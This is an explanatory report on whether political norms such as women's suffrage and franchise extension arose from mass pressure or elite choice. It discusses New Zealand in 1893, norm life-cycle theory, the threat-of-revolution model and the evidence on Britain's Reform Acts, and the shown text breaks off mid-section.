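# Do norms come from movements or from elites? Democratisation, technology governance and AI safety commitments

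## What does it mean for a norm to come from below or from above?

Political norms are shared standards of proper behaviour, such as the rule that women may vote or the rule that armies spare medical staff. Historians and political scientists disagree about how norms come to be accepted. On one view, organised people outside government press for a norm until those in power give way. On the other, people in power adopt it for their own reasons. Much of the debate is about democratisation, in which countries extend the vote and let elections decide who governs. The same question arises for rules on contested technologies and, since 2023, for the safety commitments of companies and states that develop artificial intelligence.

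In 1893 New Zealand became the first self-governing country to give women the vote in parliamentary elections. The case shows why it is hard to settle whether a norm comes from below or from above, since an account of the decision can begin with either the movement or the elites.

One version starts with the campaigners. The Women's Christian Temperance Union, which fought the sale of alcohol, had worked with other organisations to win women the vote since the mid-1880s. According to NZHistory, a government history website, they brought Parliament eight petitions with more than 9,000 signatures in 1891, and six with almost 20,000 in 1892. The 1893 petition had nearly 32,000 signatures, almost a quarter of the adult women in the country according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Liquor companies expected women to vote for prohibition and asked the upper house to reject the suffrage bill.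 Suffragists responded with mass rallies and telegrams to members of the upper house.

The other version starts in Parliament. According to Te Ara, the national online encyclopedia, proposals to enfranchise women, or at least women who paid local property rates, failed only narrowly in 1878, 1879 and 1887. The first two came years before the organised campaign. Many leading politicians favoured the reform, and the lower house passed it comfortably three years running. The obstacle was the upper house, the Legislative Council, where a quarrel among politicians let the bill through. Richard Seddon, the premier, lobbied councillors to vote it down. According to NZHistory, two opposition members who had opposed women's suffrage switched sides to embarrass him. The bill passed by 20 votes to 18, and would have failed by the same margin if those two had voted against it.

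Both versions are accurate, and more detail about 1893 would not by itself decide between them. Some of the difficulty lies in the words.

### The terms

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, report general agreement that a norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for actors of a given kind, such as states. Later chapters apply this definition to AI developers. Norms differ from other rules in their "oughtness". People who break a norm meet disapproval and feel obliged to explain themselves, and researchers can look for these reactions as evidence that the norm exists. When the United States explained why it had to go on using landmines in Korea, the explanation was evidence of an emerging norm against them, because there would have been no need to justify a practice that no one condemned. A norm need not be good. Slavery, for example, depended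 on a belief, common among slaveholders and many others, that owning people was proper.

Norms are also smaller than institutions. Finnemore and Sikkink warn against treating slavery or sovereignty as a single norm, because each is a collection of norms and practices that changed over time. Democracy is also a collection, which includes votes for women, votes for men without property and the secret ballot. These have separate histories, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

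An actor *adopts* a norm when it formally accepts it, for instance in a law, a treaty or a published policy. A norm spreads by *diffusion* when one actor's adoption makes another's more likely. Actors have *internalised* a norm when they follow it without weighing its costs each time. An actor can adopt a norm without internalising it, as when a government signs a convention but keeps looking for ways round it.

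An *elite* consists of people whose positions let them decide, or directly advise those who decide, such as rulers, officials, company leaders and recognised experts. A *social movement* is sustained collective action by people who lack the formal power to make the decision they want. The distinction depends on position, not wealth or education, so a campaigner outside Parliament belongs to the movement even if she is richer than a backbencher, who belongs to the elite.

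### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the career of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation, and argue that different people and motives drive each stage.

Emergence depends on norm entrepreneurs, people or organisations that propose a norm and work to have others accept it. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs give a problem a name and a dramatic form, and they always work against existing norms. Suffragettes broke windows and went on hunger strike because behaviour that everyone thought improper drew attention to the standard of propriety they wanted to change. Finnemore and Sikkink find the motives of such people hard to explain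 without empathy, altruism or belief in the cause, though many were pursuing their interests as they had come to understand them. Most women did not at first share the suffragists' view of women's interests, so the campaigners had to persuade them as well as the men who could vote.

Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, and in most cases they need states to take up the norm. The norm reaches a tipping point once a critical mass of states has done so, which Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively put at no less than about a third of all states. Some states count for more than others, they add, because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them or because they have moral standing. Sixty states supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 were behind the Ottawa treaty that December. Britain and France, which both produced landmines, began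 supporting the ban in the middle of that year. The ban spread even though the United States did not join.

In the cascade that follows, states that have adopted the norm press the rest to conform, through praise, censure and sometimes material rewards or penalties, and international organisations and campaign networks join in. Governments conform because they want legitimacy abroad, which helps them at home, because they want to belong among their peers, and because leaders like to think well of themselves. The final stage is internalisation, when the norm is no longer a matter of public argument; few people now debate whether women should vote, for example. Professional training and habit do much to bring this about.

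Women's suffrage is Finnemore and Sikkink's main evidence for the pattern. They cite a quantitative study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, which places the tipping point in 1930. Twenty states had adopted women's suffrage by then, 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention began the American campaign, and about 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink write that no country adopted the norm before 1930 without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but that countries afterwards adopted it without such pressure.

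If that is right, the same norm can come from below in some countries and from above in others, depending on when each adopted it. But although every early adopter had a movement, this does not show that the movement decided the outcome in each case. The United States and Britain produced several of the leading campaigners and still granted women the vote ten to twenty years after the pioneers, so a strong movement did not guarantee early success. New Zealand fits the pattern, but the presence of a movement there does not account for the part Seddon's opponents played.

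Not every norm completes the cycle. Many of the people who campaigned for women's suffrage campaigned against alcohol with comparable energy, but the temperance norm never reached a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms of equal rights, and norms against bodily harm to innocent people, spread more easily than others. They concede that scholars could not yet explain why norms tip or predict when they will.

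### Two mechanisms inside the state

The life cycle treats states mostly as single actors. The political scientist Jeffrey Checkel studied what happens inside them, asking how a norm that already exists abroad reaches policymakers over months or a few years. Checkel (1999), in *(Regional) Norms and (Domestic) Social Mobilization*, distinguishes a "bottom-up" process, usually called social mobilisation, from a "top-down" one, usually called social learning.

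Social mobilisation begins when activists, churches or trade unions pick up an international norm and cite it against their own government. Some act alone. Others join networks abroad, so that officials face pressure from both home and other countries, a pattern that Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink named the boomerang. Officials weigh resisting against giving way and change the policy, usually without changing their beliefs. The norm constrains them, much as the prospect of a fine would. Checkel's standard example is pressure from Greenpeace. He notes that some researchers allow for officials' beliefs to change later, perhaps after five to ten years of sustained campaigning.

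Social learning begins inside government. When a policy fails, or officials face a situation on which they have no settled view, they look for information and encounter the norm, often through experts or foreign colleagues who argue for it. Checkel (1999), in *International Institutions and Socialization*, separates two outcomes. In simple learning, officials find a better means to an end they already had. In complex learning, they revise the end itself. This process does not require protest, and in several instances Checkel found that officials had changed their minds before any mobilisation.

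In *Why Comply?*, Checkel expects learning to be more likely in a group whose members share a professional training, meet often, believe that existing policy has failed and work out of the public eye. He expects persuasion to work best on newcomers who hold few fixed views on the subject. It also helps if the group respects the persuader, and if the persuader argues instead of lecturing. He offers these as hypotheses, and his cases are meant only to show that they are plausible. The privacy condition also makes learning hard to study, because outsiders cannot watch officials where they are most open to argument.

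Checkel objected that other scholars of norms wrote as though mobilisation explained everything. They saw "politics as social protest", in which officials were morally suspect, passive until someone pushed them, and moved only by calculation. He traces this habit partly to research on social movements, which he calls "deeply bottom-up" and from which scholars of norms had borrowed. Their choice of cases reinforced it, because much of the work concerned human rights under repressive governments, where rulers want things to stay as they are and the demand for change does start below. In response, he cites Hugh Heclo, a scholar of social policy, who said that politicians "puzzle" as well as "power", meaning that they spend part of their time working out what to do and only part of it imposing their will. Checkel considers the protest view incomplete rather than wrong. He also thinks that scholars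 who had invoked learning gave inadequate evidence for it. For example, an earlier book by Finnemore described international norms as "teaching" states but included no fieldwork at the national level, and Checkel objects that without it nobody could tell how the norms affected officials there.

He argues that the mechanism depends largely on a country's domestic structure, meaning how its institutions connect state and society. He expects mobilisation where social groups have strong channels into policymaking, as in the United States; a mixture of mobilisation and learning where the relation is more complex, as in Germany; and mostly learning in centralised states that shield officials from the public, such as Ukraine in the 1990s. The subject also matters, since human rights attract campaigners while the details of regulatory reform tend to stay with specialists. Boerzel and Risse, in *Conceptualizing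 the domestic impact of Europe*, recast the two mechanisms as a rationalist and a sociological route to change. They also point out that opponents can resist more easily in a system with many veto points, where someone can block a decision. New Zealand's Legislative Council was one such point, and it blocked women's suffrage in 1891 and 1892.

### Four questions in place of one

Checkel also mentions that a government may accept a norm because a stronger power imposes it. That too is "from above", though it has little to do with officials puzzling over a failed policy. The phrase "bottom-up or top-down" combines four questions: who proposed the norm, who pressed for it, who decided, and who keeps it in force. The answers can differ within a single case. This four-part test is this report's own, and it allows comparison of cases as different as a suffrage bill and a company's safety policy.

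The main evidence for who proposed a norm is whether the first bill, draft or pamphlet came before or after a movement formed. In New Zealand, bills to give women the vote nearly passed in 1878 and 1879, which suggests that politicians proposed it first. Dates can mislead if the first bill responded to earlier agitation that left no organisation behind, so the search has to go back further than the first formal proposal.

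*Who pressed for it?* Petitions and marches usually leave a public record, so it is generally easier to find out who took part than whether they made a difference. The best evidence comes from comparing the adopter with similar countries or companies that had no movement, and with places where a strong movement got nothing. Finnemore and Sikkink make this kind of comparison when they contrast adopters before and after 1930. Timing helps here too, since a concession that came before the protest cannot have been a response to it.

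The people who formally adopt a norm are nearly always an elite, because a movement by definition lacks the power to make the decision. It is more informative to ask why they acted, but public speeches are poor evidence of that. Ministers who gave in to a crowd have every reason to claim conviction, and those who acted from conviction may find it convenient to cite public demand. Private records such as minutes, letters and diaries are better evidence. Checkel interviewed members of a Council of Europe committee that rewrote European rules on dual citizenship, and checked their accounts against confidential summaries of the meetings. He reasoned that someone who only pretended to have been persuaded would probably give different reasons in private. He concluded that some members had begun by bargaining and ended by rethinking what they wanted.

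Even good records of motive don't show whether the decision would have happened anyway, so the researcher again needs comparison. Checkel raises this question about his own German case, where he thinks citizenship law might well have become more liberal without either the European norm or the campaigners who cited it.

*Who keeps it in force?* The people who win a norm are often not the people who maintain it. After the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross committee helped states teach soldiers the new rules and publicised violations. It is easier to tell whether people have internalised a norm when obeying it becomes burdensome, a new government takes office or the monitors leave. If conduct slips as soon as the pressure lifts, they had not internalised it. Private records can show whether officials discussed abandoning the norm, and a comparison with places that lost their monitors can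 show how much the monitoring mattered. In New Zealand, women's suffrage created voters with a reason to defend it. More than 90,000 women voted in November 1893, so any politician who wanted to reverse the reform would have had to seek their votes.

### The populist and the elitist account

The *populist account* holds that norms such as democracy win adoption because mass pressure forces them on those in power. The *elitist account* holds that those in power adopt them for reasons of their own, such as rivalry, interest or conviction. In his study of the suffrage, the political scientist Adam Przeworski used an older wording of the question, whether the vote was "conquered or granted". The two accounts only partly match Checkel's mechanisms. In the populist account, change happens through social mobilisation, but social learning is only one of the routes that the elitist account allows.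 The two councillors who crossed over to embarrass Seddon, for example, do not seem to have learned anything about women's rights, but their votes still count for the elitist account because they acted out of rivalry.

"Populist" and "elitist" here describe where a norm came from. "Populist" also has an everyday meaning, a political style in which a leader claims to speak for the real people against a corrupt establishment. Checkel uses that meaning when he writes, in a later conference paper, of "populist mobilizations" against a globalised economy. If a president who was populist in the everyday sense imposed a new norm by decree, with no movement demanding it, that would be evidence for the elitist account. Calling a decision "elitist" does not imply approval of the people who made it.

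## Was the vote won by the threat of revolution?

When a country extends the vote to poorer men, existing voters can expect to pay higher taxes. Britain's Parliament enfranchised large numbers of working-class men in 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927. Existing voters therefore had good reason to refuse. If they were worried about unrest, they could have offered the poor money and kept control of Parliament.

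In their influential paper *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Acemoglu and Robinson argue that Western elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Payments to the poor could not remove the danger, they argue, because the poor had no reason to believe the payments would continue. This is a version of the populist account in which the masses need not revolt, as long as those in power think they might.

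### The model

The model has two players. The elite are a rich minority who hold power at the start, and the poor are the majority. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the members of each group as identical, so each group acts as one person. The game runs for an unlimited number of periods, and both sides value income next period somewhat less than income now. Each period has the same steps:

1. Both sides learn whether conditions favour a revolution. They do so with probability q, whatever happened in the period before.
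2. The elite decide whether to extend the vote. If they keep power, they set the tax rate, and the state divides the revenue equally among everyone.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. In favourable conditions a revolt always succeeds. The poor take over the country's capital, though the upheaval destroys part of it, and the elite lose everything.
4. If the poor have the vote and do not revolt, they set the tax rate themselves.

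Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a revolt in unfavourable conditions would destroy all the capital, so the poor never revolt then. Taxes have a ceiling in their model because above a certain rate people would move their capital into household production, which the state cannot tax. They also assume that nobody can take the vote away once it is granted.

If conditions favour revolution, the elite could hold on to power, raise taxes and pay the poor. But the poor know that once the danger passes, the elite will gain nothing by paying and will cut the tax to zero. Economists call this a commitment problem, meaning that a promise is hard to believe when the person making it will later be free to break it. The poor will revolt if payments that last only as long as the danger are worth less to them than a revolution.

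Extending the vote solves the problem by letting the people who gain from taxes set them. It costs the elite more than temporary payments would, because they also pay when there is no threat of revolution. They accept this because they keep part of their wealth, whereas a revolution would leave them with none.

One objection is that the poor could punish a broken promise at the next opportunity, which would give the elite a reason to keep paying. In an appendix, Acemoglu and Robinson find that such punishment lets the elite avoid extending the vote in more cases, but that the poor still cannot rely on being paid when the threat of revolution is rare enough.

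### A worked example

This example applies Acemoglu and Robinson's formula to invented numbers. Suppose the poor gain 10 in each period in which the elite pays them the most it can. The discount factor is 0.9, so a gain next period counts for nine-tenths of the same gain today. A revolution is worth 60 to the poor.

If the poor have the vote, they gain 10 in every period. Discounted, these gains are 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which adds up to 100, with 10 coming now and 90 later. If the elite keep power and pay only under threat, the poor still receive 10 now but receive each later payment only with probability q, so the transfers are worth 10 + 90q.

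When q is 0.2, the transfers are worth 28. That is less than the 60 from revolution, so the elite must extend the vote. When q is 0.7, the transfers are worth 73, which is enough to prevent a revolt. The elite could then pay less than the full 10, since a little over 8 in each threatened period would bring the total to 60. Transfers become enough to prevent a revolt when q reaches about 0.56, where 10 + 90q equals 60.

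Greater inequality raises this threshold because the poor have more to seize, and in the full model the value of revolution grows faster than the value of transfers. If revolution were worth 80 in the example, the threshold would rise to about 0.78, and transfers at a q of 0.7 would no longer prevent a revolt. If it were worth more than 100, even the vote would not prevent one.

Acemoglu and Robinson use this part of the argument to explain why some countries avoided both revolution and democracy for a long time. South Korea and Taiwan redistributed land early, when their rulers feared communism. South Korea's 1949 reform covered half of its farmland. Both countries then remained fairly equal and democratised much later.

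### Why a constant threat can delay the vote

The model predicts that the vote will come later where the poor are better organised. When q is high, the poor can threaten revolution in most periods, so the elite will have to keep paying them in most periods, and the poor can count on the money. A strong and permanent labour movement would therefore win welfare payments, while a weaker one that could only rarely threaten revolution would win the vote.

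Acemoglu and Robinson use Germany as their example. In the late nineteenth century the German Social Democrats were by far the largest left-wing party in Europe. Britain and France had no strong socialist parties, yet they extended the vote, while Germany under Otto von Bismarck built a welfare state. On their account, Germany became democratic only in 1919, after military collapse had produced an exceptional threat of revolution.

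*Conquered or Granted?* (Przeworski 2009) disputes this reading. Germany introduced broad male suffrage when it unified, so the vote did not come late. Przeworski also cites the economic historian Peter Lindert, who found that Bismarck's insurance programmes redistributed very little. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that all men over 25 could vote after 1870, but reply that landlords controlled voting in the countryside and that parliament could not appoint ministers.

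That reply is plausible as history, but it makes Germany weak support for the model's most distinctive prediction. In the model, whoever has the vote controls taxation, but imperial Germany's government granted the vote without giving up that control. If the insurance programmes barely redistributed income, it is also hard to see them as the transfers that kept the poor from revolting.

French history casts doubt on the assumption that the vote is permanent. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but restrictions in 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men, and a coup followed in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that coups happen, but argue that excluding people becomes harder once they have voting rights and parties to represent them. If so, the vote would be a stronger commitment than a promise of money, though a determined government could still break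 it.

### From case histories to statistics

Acemoglu and Robinson support their theory mainly with the histories of Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Earl Grey, whose government passed Britain's first Reform Act in 1832, told Parliament he was reforming "to preserve, not to overthrow". Riots in Hyde Park in July 1866 came shortly before Britain's reform of 1867. Sweden's parliament accepted full democracy after labour protests in November 1918 convinced conservatives that revolution was possible.

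Grey was trying to persuade men of property to vote for reform, so he had reason to stress the danger whether or not he feared it. Acemoglu and Robinson claim less than the title of their article might suggest. They say that other motives contributed, and they don't apply their explanation to votes for women, which they attribute mostly to changing social values because those votes did not shift income from rich to poor. The political scientist Daniel Treisman counted transitions worldwide, as a later chapter describes, and found few that fit the model.

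The theory also predicts redistribution after reform. Acemoglu and Robinson report that the share of British ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900, and that Sweden had no redistribution before 1920. Przeworski objects that using this kind of evidence means assuming that later events were consequences of earlier ones. The time between reform and the measured change varies by country, depending on which years have data.

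Case histories have a further limit. Unrest was common in the nineteenth century, so a researcher can find some before almost any reform.

Przeworski compared reforms more widely by building a dataset of suffrage rules since the first representative institutions. It covers the whole world except countries, such as the United States, where the rules differed between states or provinces. He concludes that the poorer classes "fought their way into the representative institutions". Different parties then organised them, and those parties treated votes for women as a means of winning elections. He also tested whether rulers gave men the vote in order to recruit them as soldiers, and found that the size of the armed forces never mattered.

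His evidence on unrest doesn't cover the period when the theory most needs support. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen 2014) points out that he could test the effect of riots and strikes only for the years after the First World War, when many European men already had the vote. He also compared unrest with reform without allowing for other influences.

Riots and strikes are an imperfect measure of what rulers feared. A riot over bread prices may not frighten anyone in government, and a government facing a serious threat may give way before anyone riots or strikes, leaving no trace of the threat in the records. Przeworski himself calls the threat in Acemoglu and Robinson's model "slippery" to interpret.

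### Revolutions next door

Aidt and Jensen dealt with the measurement problem by using revolutions in neighbouring countries as a proxy for the threat at home. News of a revolution nearby can encourage a government's opponents and persuade the government that they might succeed. In March 1848 the king of Denmark watched revolution spread across central Europe. On 18 March, with a crowd outside his palace, he promised concessions, including a wider franchise.

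Aidt and Jensen listed 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938. Each lasted at least a month and involved rival armed groups that controlled important parts of the state and each had substantial popular support. They used the 16 largest events for their main analysis and, in some versions, gave more weight to events in countries that were nearby or had a related language. They compared these events with the share of men who could vote in 12 Western European countries, and with the dates of suffrage reforms in a wider group of up to 21 countries.

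One additional revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men with the vote and a 75 per cent increase in the odds of a suffrage reform. Yearly odds of 4 to 100, for example, would become 7 to 100.

These figures do not by themselves show that revolution abroad caused reform at home, since both might have had the same cause. Liberal ideas could have inspired both revolutionaries in Paris and reforming ministers in Copenhagen. Aidt and Jensen controlled for income, schooling, urban growth and war, and for shocks that hit all countries in the same two-year period. They also counted how many of about 370 writers, politicians and other supporters of liberal ideas lived in each country and how many were abroad. Adding these counts hardly changed the result. When they controlled for a separate shock in each year, the estimate was somewhat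 smaller and, in one version, only weakly significant.

The dates count against the reverse explanation, that reform in one country encouraged people elsewhere to make demands that ended in revolution. In the waves of 1820, 1830 and 1848, the revolutions came before the reforms everywhere except Switzerland. Aidt and Jensen also calculated that, to explain the whole result, a hidden cause would have to matter between 2.5 and 5.9 times as much as all the factors they had measured. They consider this highly implausible, although the calculation cannot rule it out.

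The study is good evidence that fear of revolution encouraged reform, but it explains much less about why the elite extended the vote instead of redistributing money. Aidt and Jensen leave transfers out of their version of the model, so they do not test the commitment problem or the prediction about constant threats. They add repression as an alternative, and expect rulers to choose it when it is easy or when they would lose a great deal under democracy.

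The evidence also complicates the idea of pressure from below. A king who gives way after hearing news from Paris is reacting to what his own subjects might do, but a movement at home may have done little to persuade him. Aidt and Jensen deliberately exclude revolutions inside the country from their measure, so it cannot show how much a domestic movement added.

Research on Africa looks at domestic unrest and handles the problem of a shared cause differently. Aidt and his colleague Gabriel Leon studied riots that followed droughts, because no government or movement chooses when a drought occurs. Drought lowers incomes, so people have less to lose by protesting, and it drives people from the countryside into crowded cities. *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015), a Naked Capitalism column on their work, reports that the effect of drought on riots raised the probability of democratic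 change by 16.7 percentage points. The method assumes that drought affects democracy only through riots. A government might also make concessions because drought reduced its revenue, in which case the estimate would be too high.

### The Reform Act of 1832

Britain's first Reform Act lets us examine more closely who feared revolution and how they responded. Before the Act passed in 1832, between 2 and 3 per cent of the English population could vote. Large industrial cities such as Manchester had no members of Parliament, while some nearly empty boroughs had two, often chosen by a local landowner.

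In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began to destroy threshing machines. Over the following months the unrest spread across southern and eastern England, where labourers burned haystacks and farm buildings and demanded money from landowners, tenant farmers and clergymen. People called these the Swing riots, after a mythical Captain Swing whose name appeared on threatening letters. Most historians attribute them to low pay, unemployment and poor harvests, and find little sign that the rioters had clear aims for Parliament.

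Earl Grey's Whig party took office in November 1830, when the riots were at their height. His reform bill passed an early vote in the House of Commons on 22 March 1831 by 302 to 301. That margin was too small to overcome the House of Lords, so he asked the king for an election, which became in effect a referendum on reform. The Whigs won a solid majority. The Lords still rejected the bill that October, and Grey resigned in May 1832 when he could not get it through. Protests followed in the industrial towns, and the king promised to appoint as many new lords as the bill needed. The Lords then let the bill pass, and it became law on 7 June.

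In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) studied the 1831 election by mapping 2,818 Swing riots and counting how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Whigs and the few Radicals supported reform while nearly all Tories opposed it, so the winning candidate's party shows which side a constituency took. Reformers' average share of seats rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831.

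Constituencies with more riots nearby moved further towards the Whigs. After allowing for earlier party support and local conditions, Aidt and Franck estimate that the riots explain about half of the rise in Whig support. But riots may have been more common in places that were already turning for or against reform. Because the unrest had spread along the roads from Sevenoaks, the village in Kent where it began, they also used each constituency's travel time from there. Travel time helps to predict how many riots a constituency had, and they assume that it did not affect the vote in any other way. The estimates based on travel time were large enough to explain the whole rise. As a check, they tested whether the riots were linked to the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of the riots, and found no link.

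In *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, Saiegh (2024) argues that Aidt and Franck's larger estimates arise because they ignored the possibility that the effect of riots may not rise in a straight line with their number, or may differ between constituencies. After accounting for both, he finds no support for the claims that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill or that fear of revolution drove voters to the Whigs.

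The smaller estimate, half of the rise, is about seven percentage points. Without those points the Whigs would have won roughly half of the English seats instead of a clear majority, so the effect is still important, provided that riots caused it. The stronger claim that the Whigs owed their whole gain to the riots rests on the estimates that Saiegh rejects.

Members of Parliament seem to have responded to peaceful pressure instead. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Aidt and Franck also analysed the vote of 22 March 1831, by members who had won their seats before most of the riots. After allowing for party and the character of each constituency, they found that peaceful demonstrations, meetings and petitions had a direct effect on how members voted, but Swing riots did not. This evidence favours the populist account in general more than the threat of revolution in particular,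 and it makes the British case look more like New Zealand's petitions for women's suffrage.

The contents of the Act also fit the model poorly. It raised the electorate to between 4 and 6 per cent of the English population, mainly by enfranchising better-off householders and tenants. The labourers who had rioted did not gain the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson note that in their model a partial extension works as a commitment only if it makes the poor a majority of voters. They suggest that a version with a middle class could account for gradual reform. Aidt and Franck's explanation is that voters hoped a limited reform would separate radical leaders from the rural and urban poor. If so, the Act could serve its purpose without promising the labourers anything.

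### What investors thought

Some researchers have turned from politicians' speeches to the behaviour of investors. In the Broadstreet blog post *How Did Democracy Emerge?*, Aditya Dasgupta explains the reasoning. Investors who thought a government might fall would pay less for its bonds, so the surviving prices are evidence of what they believed at the time.

Dasgupta and Ziblatt (2015), in *How Did Britain Democratize?*, studied consols, British government bonds that paid 3 per cent interest a year and had no repayment date. A bond's yield is its interest as a share of its price, so the yield rises when nervous investors push the price down. In the four years around the 1832 Act, the highest yield was 0.65 percentage points above the lowest. The gap was 0.31 points around the 1867 reform and 0.21 points around the 1884 reform. At the worst point of the 1832 crisis, consols were worth 16.6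 per cent less than before it began.

The bond market figures for 1832 and 1867 suggest that investors saw real danger. The figures for 1884 do not, because the market was calmer then than in about nine-tenths of comparable periods. Yet Acemoglu and Robinson name disorder as an important factor in that reform too. Dasgupta and Ziblatt found that yields reacted to deadlock in Parliament as well as to street unrest.

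Yields fell as each reform approached and passed. In the 1830s and 1840s the Chartists, a mass movement, demanded a much wider suffrage, and yields also fell after the government suppressed them in 1842 and 1848. Investors apparently believed that either reform or repression would restore order. So even if the danger was real, it does not explain why the government chose reform in 1832 and repression in 1848.

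Cox and Saiegh (2021), in *Suffrage Reform and Financial Volatility*, doubt that investors in 1832 feared revolution in Britain at all. A revolution in France in July 1830 had unsettled markets across Europe, and London investors also held foreign bonds. When they removed the movements that British government bonds, known as consols, shared with foreign markets, consols behaved much as they did in normal times. French bonds did not, which suggests that the method can detect a revolution when there is one. Cox and Saiegh also found that daily consol prices reacted mainly to the possibility of a change of government.

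Removing those shared movements could also remove some of the effect of the fear of revolution. Aidt and Jensen argue that revolution in one country makes people expect it in another. If news from Paris made British investors fear an uprising at home, part of that fear would show up as a movement shared with the French market, and the adjustment would remove it.

Two of Cox and Saiegh's other findings do not depend on that adjustment. Land was what the old elite had most to lose in a revolution, yet its price rose by 2.8 per cent in 1830 and 1.8 per cent in 1831, before falling by 1.8 per cent in 1832. Land changed hands too rarely for its price to be a sensitive measure, as their own account of the market implies. They also found that investors could reduce their risk by holding a mixture of securities that all depended on the existing regime. If investors had expected the regime to fall,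 this should not have helped, because all the securities would have lost value together.

Turner and Zhan, as described in a working paper by Aidt and Franck, found that London share prices fell in response to the 1867 reform bill. They argue that prices should have risen if the reform had prevented a revolution. This would follow if investors believed that the alternative to reform was revolution. But if investors expected the government to keep order by force, a bill that would raise their taxes was bad news even to those who took the unrest seriously.

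Dasgupta and Ziblatt later compared reforms in many countries. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a textbook website, they found that extending the franchise made bond investors more afraid that governments would default, though this reaction weakened over time. In Britain, by contrast, they had found that investors were relieved. The finding across countries supports Acemoglu and Robinson's starting assumption, since government bondholders did expect to lose when poorer people gained the vote.

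## Did elites extend the vote for reasons of their own?

In Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, the elite act as one person, who always loses when poorer people gain the vote. Elitist accounts usually begin with divisions inside the elite. Mill owners and landed aristocrats in nineteenth-century England wanted different laws, and party leaders wanted to beat each other. If some of them stood to gain from a larger electorate, they might have supported extending the vote without any threat from below.

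### Sewers instead of favours

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that most existing voters can benefit from extending the vote to others. A politician can offer public goods, such as clean water, which help everyone, or jobs and contracts, which he can direct to the voters most likely to change sides. When few people vote, favours to a small group can win an election, and the other voters get little. As the electorate grows, the same money wins over a smaller share of voters, so public goods become the better offer.

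To illustrate their simplest example, suppose 100 people have £1 each and 50 of them can vote. A public good would cost the whole £100 and be worth £3 to each person. If one party promises the public good, its rival can win by promising slightly more than £3 each to 33 voters, a majority of the 50. The other 17 voters pay their pound and get nothing. If all 100 could vote, 33 votes would no longer be enough, so both parties would promise the public good. The 17 neglected voters would be £3 better off, and the favoured 33 would lose almost nothing.

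In the full model, some existing voters lose from reform, but a majority gains if the public good is valuable enough. If no public good is worth having, every existing voter opposes reform. Lizzeri and Persico therefore expect reform when public goods become more valuable, followed by a shift in spending towards those goods.

They find both in Britain. Towns grew so fast that their water and drainage failed. Life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29 years in the 1830s, and cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832. Disease spread from poor districts to rich ones, so voters had their own reason to want sewers. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, largely because of work on water, sewers and roads. Spending on poor relief fell from 2 per cent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the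 century. In 1834, two years after the first Reform Act, Parliament gave wealthier property owners up to six votes each for the boards that controlled poor relief, which an elite trying to buy off the poor would have had little reason to do.

Some reformers described their aims in these terms. Joseph Parkes, secretary of the royal commission on town government, wrote privately in 1835 that municipal reform was "the steam engine for the Mill built by Parliamentary Reform". But most of the statements Lizzeri and Persico quote date from 1822 to 1835, so they are better evidence about the first Reform Act than about later ones. The spending figures could also have another explanation, because poor people wanted clean water too and may have voted for it once they could.

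Acemoglu and Robinson stress that taxes had risen steeply by 1927, while Lizzeri and Persico note that taxes were still a smaller share of national income in 1900 than in 1800. Both are right, because most of the increase came late. Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear of revolution may have contributed to reform, and claim only that their model can explain reform without it.

### Choosing the voters

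In Lizzeri and Persico's model, swing voters do best under the old system. Llavador and Oxoby (2004), in *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise*, object that the real beneficiaries were landed aristocrats. In their own model, landowners and capitalists each have a party, and the parties disagree about whether the state should raise taxes to promote industry, for example by building railways. Landowners want no such spending, capitalists want some, and industrial workers want even more because the spending raises their wages. Farm workers want little, or vote with their landlords out of loyalty or religion.

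Each party extends the vote to people who will support its policy. Liberals enfranchise enough industrial workers to outvote the landowners and then stop, because more working-class voters would push taxes higher than capitalists want. Conservatives restrict the vote to the rich if landowners are numerous enough to win that way. If there are too few landowners, and the rural population is large and loyal, conservatives may give the vote to everyone.

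Conservatives sometimes extended the vote further than liberals did, which is hard to explain as a response to revolution but would make sense if they expected to gain votes. Otto von Bismarck gave all adult men the vote in the North German Confederation in 1867 and in the German Empire in 1871, because he expected rural voters to outvote the liberals. Chilean conservatives extended the vote to poorer farmers in 1874 for a similar reason. In Switzerland in 1848, victorious Liberals extended the vote less widely than the Conservatives had proposed.

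The theory can explain almost any reform after the fact. It can account for conservatives either widening or narrowing the vote, and for farm workers following their landlords because of wages, religion or the king. It is most convincing where records show how a leader expected the new voters to behave, as they do for Bismarck. He was partly wrong, because socialists also benefited from his reform. He responded with a law against them in 1878.

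### Property and parties

In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, elites fear that the poor will take their wealth. Ansell and Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratisation* that people with new wealth have more to fear from the existing rulers, who can tax or confiscate it at will, than from the poor. The newly wealthy therefore want a share of power to protect their property.

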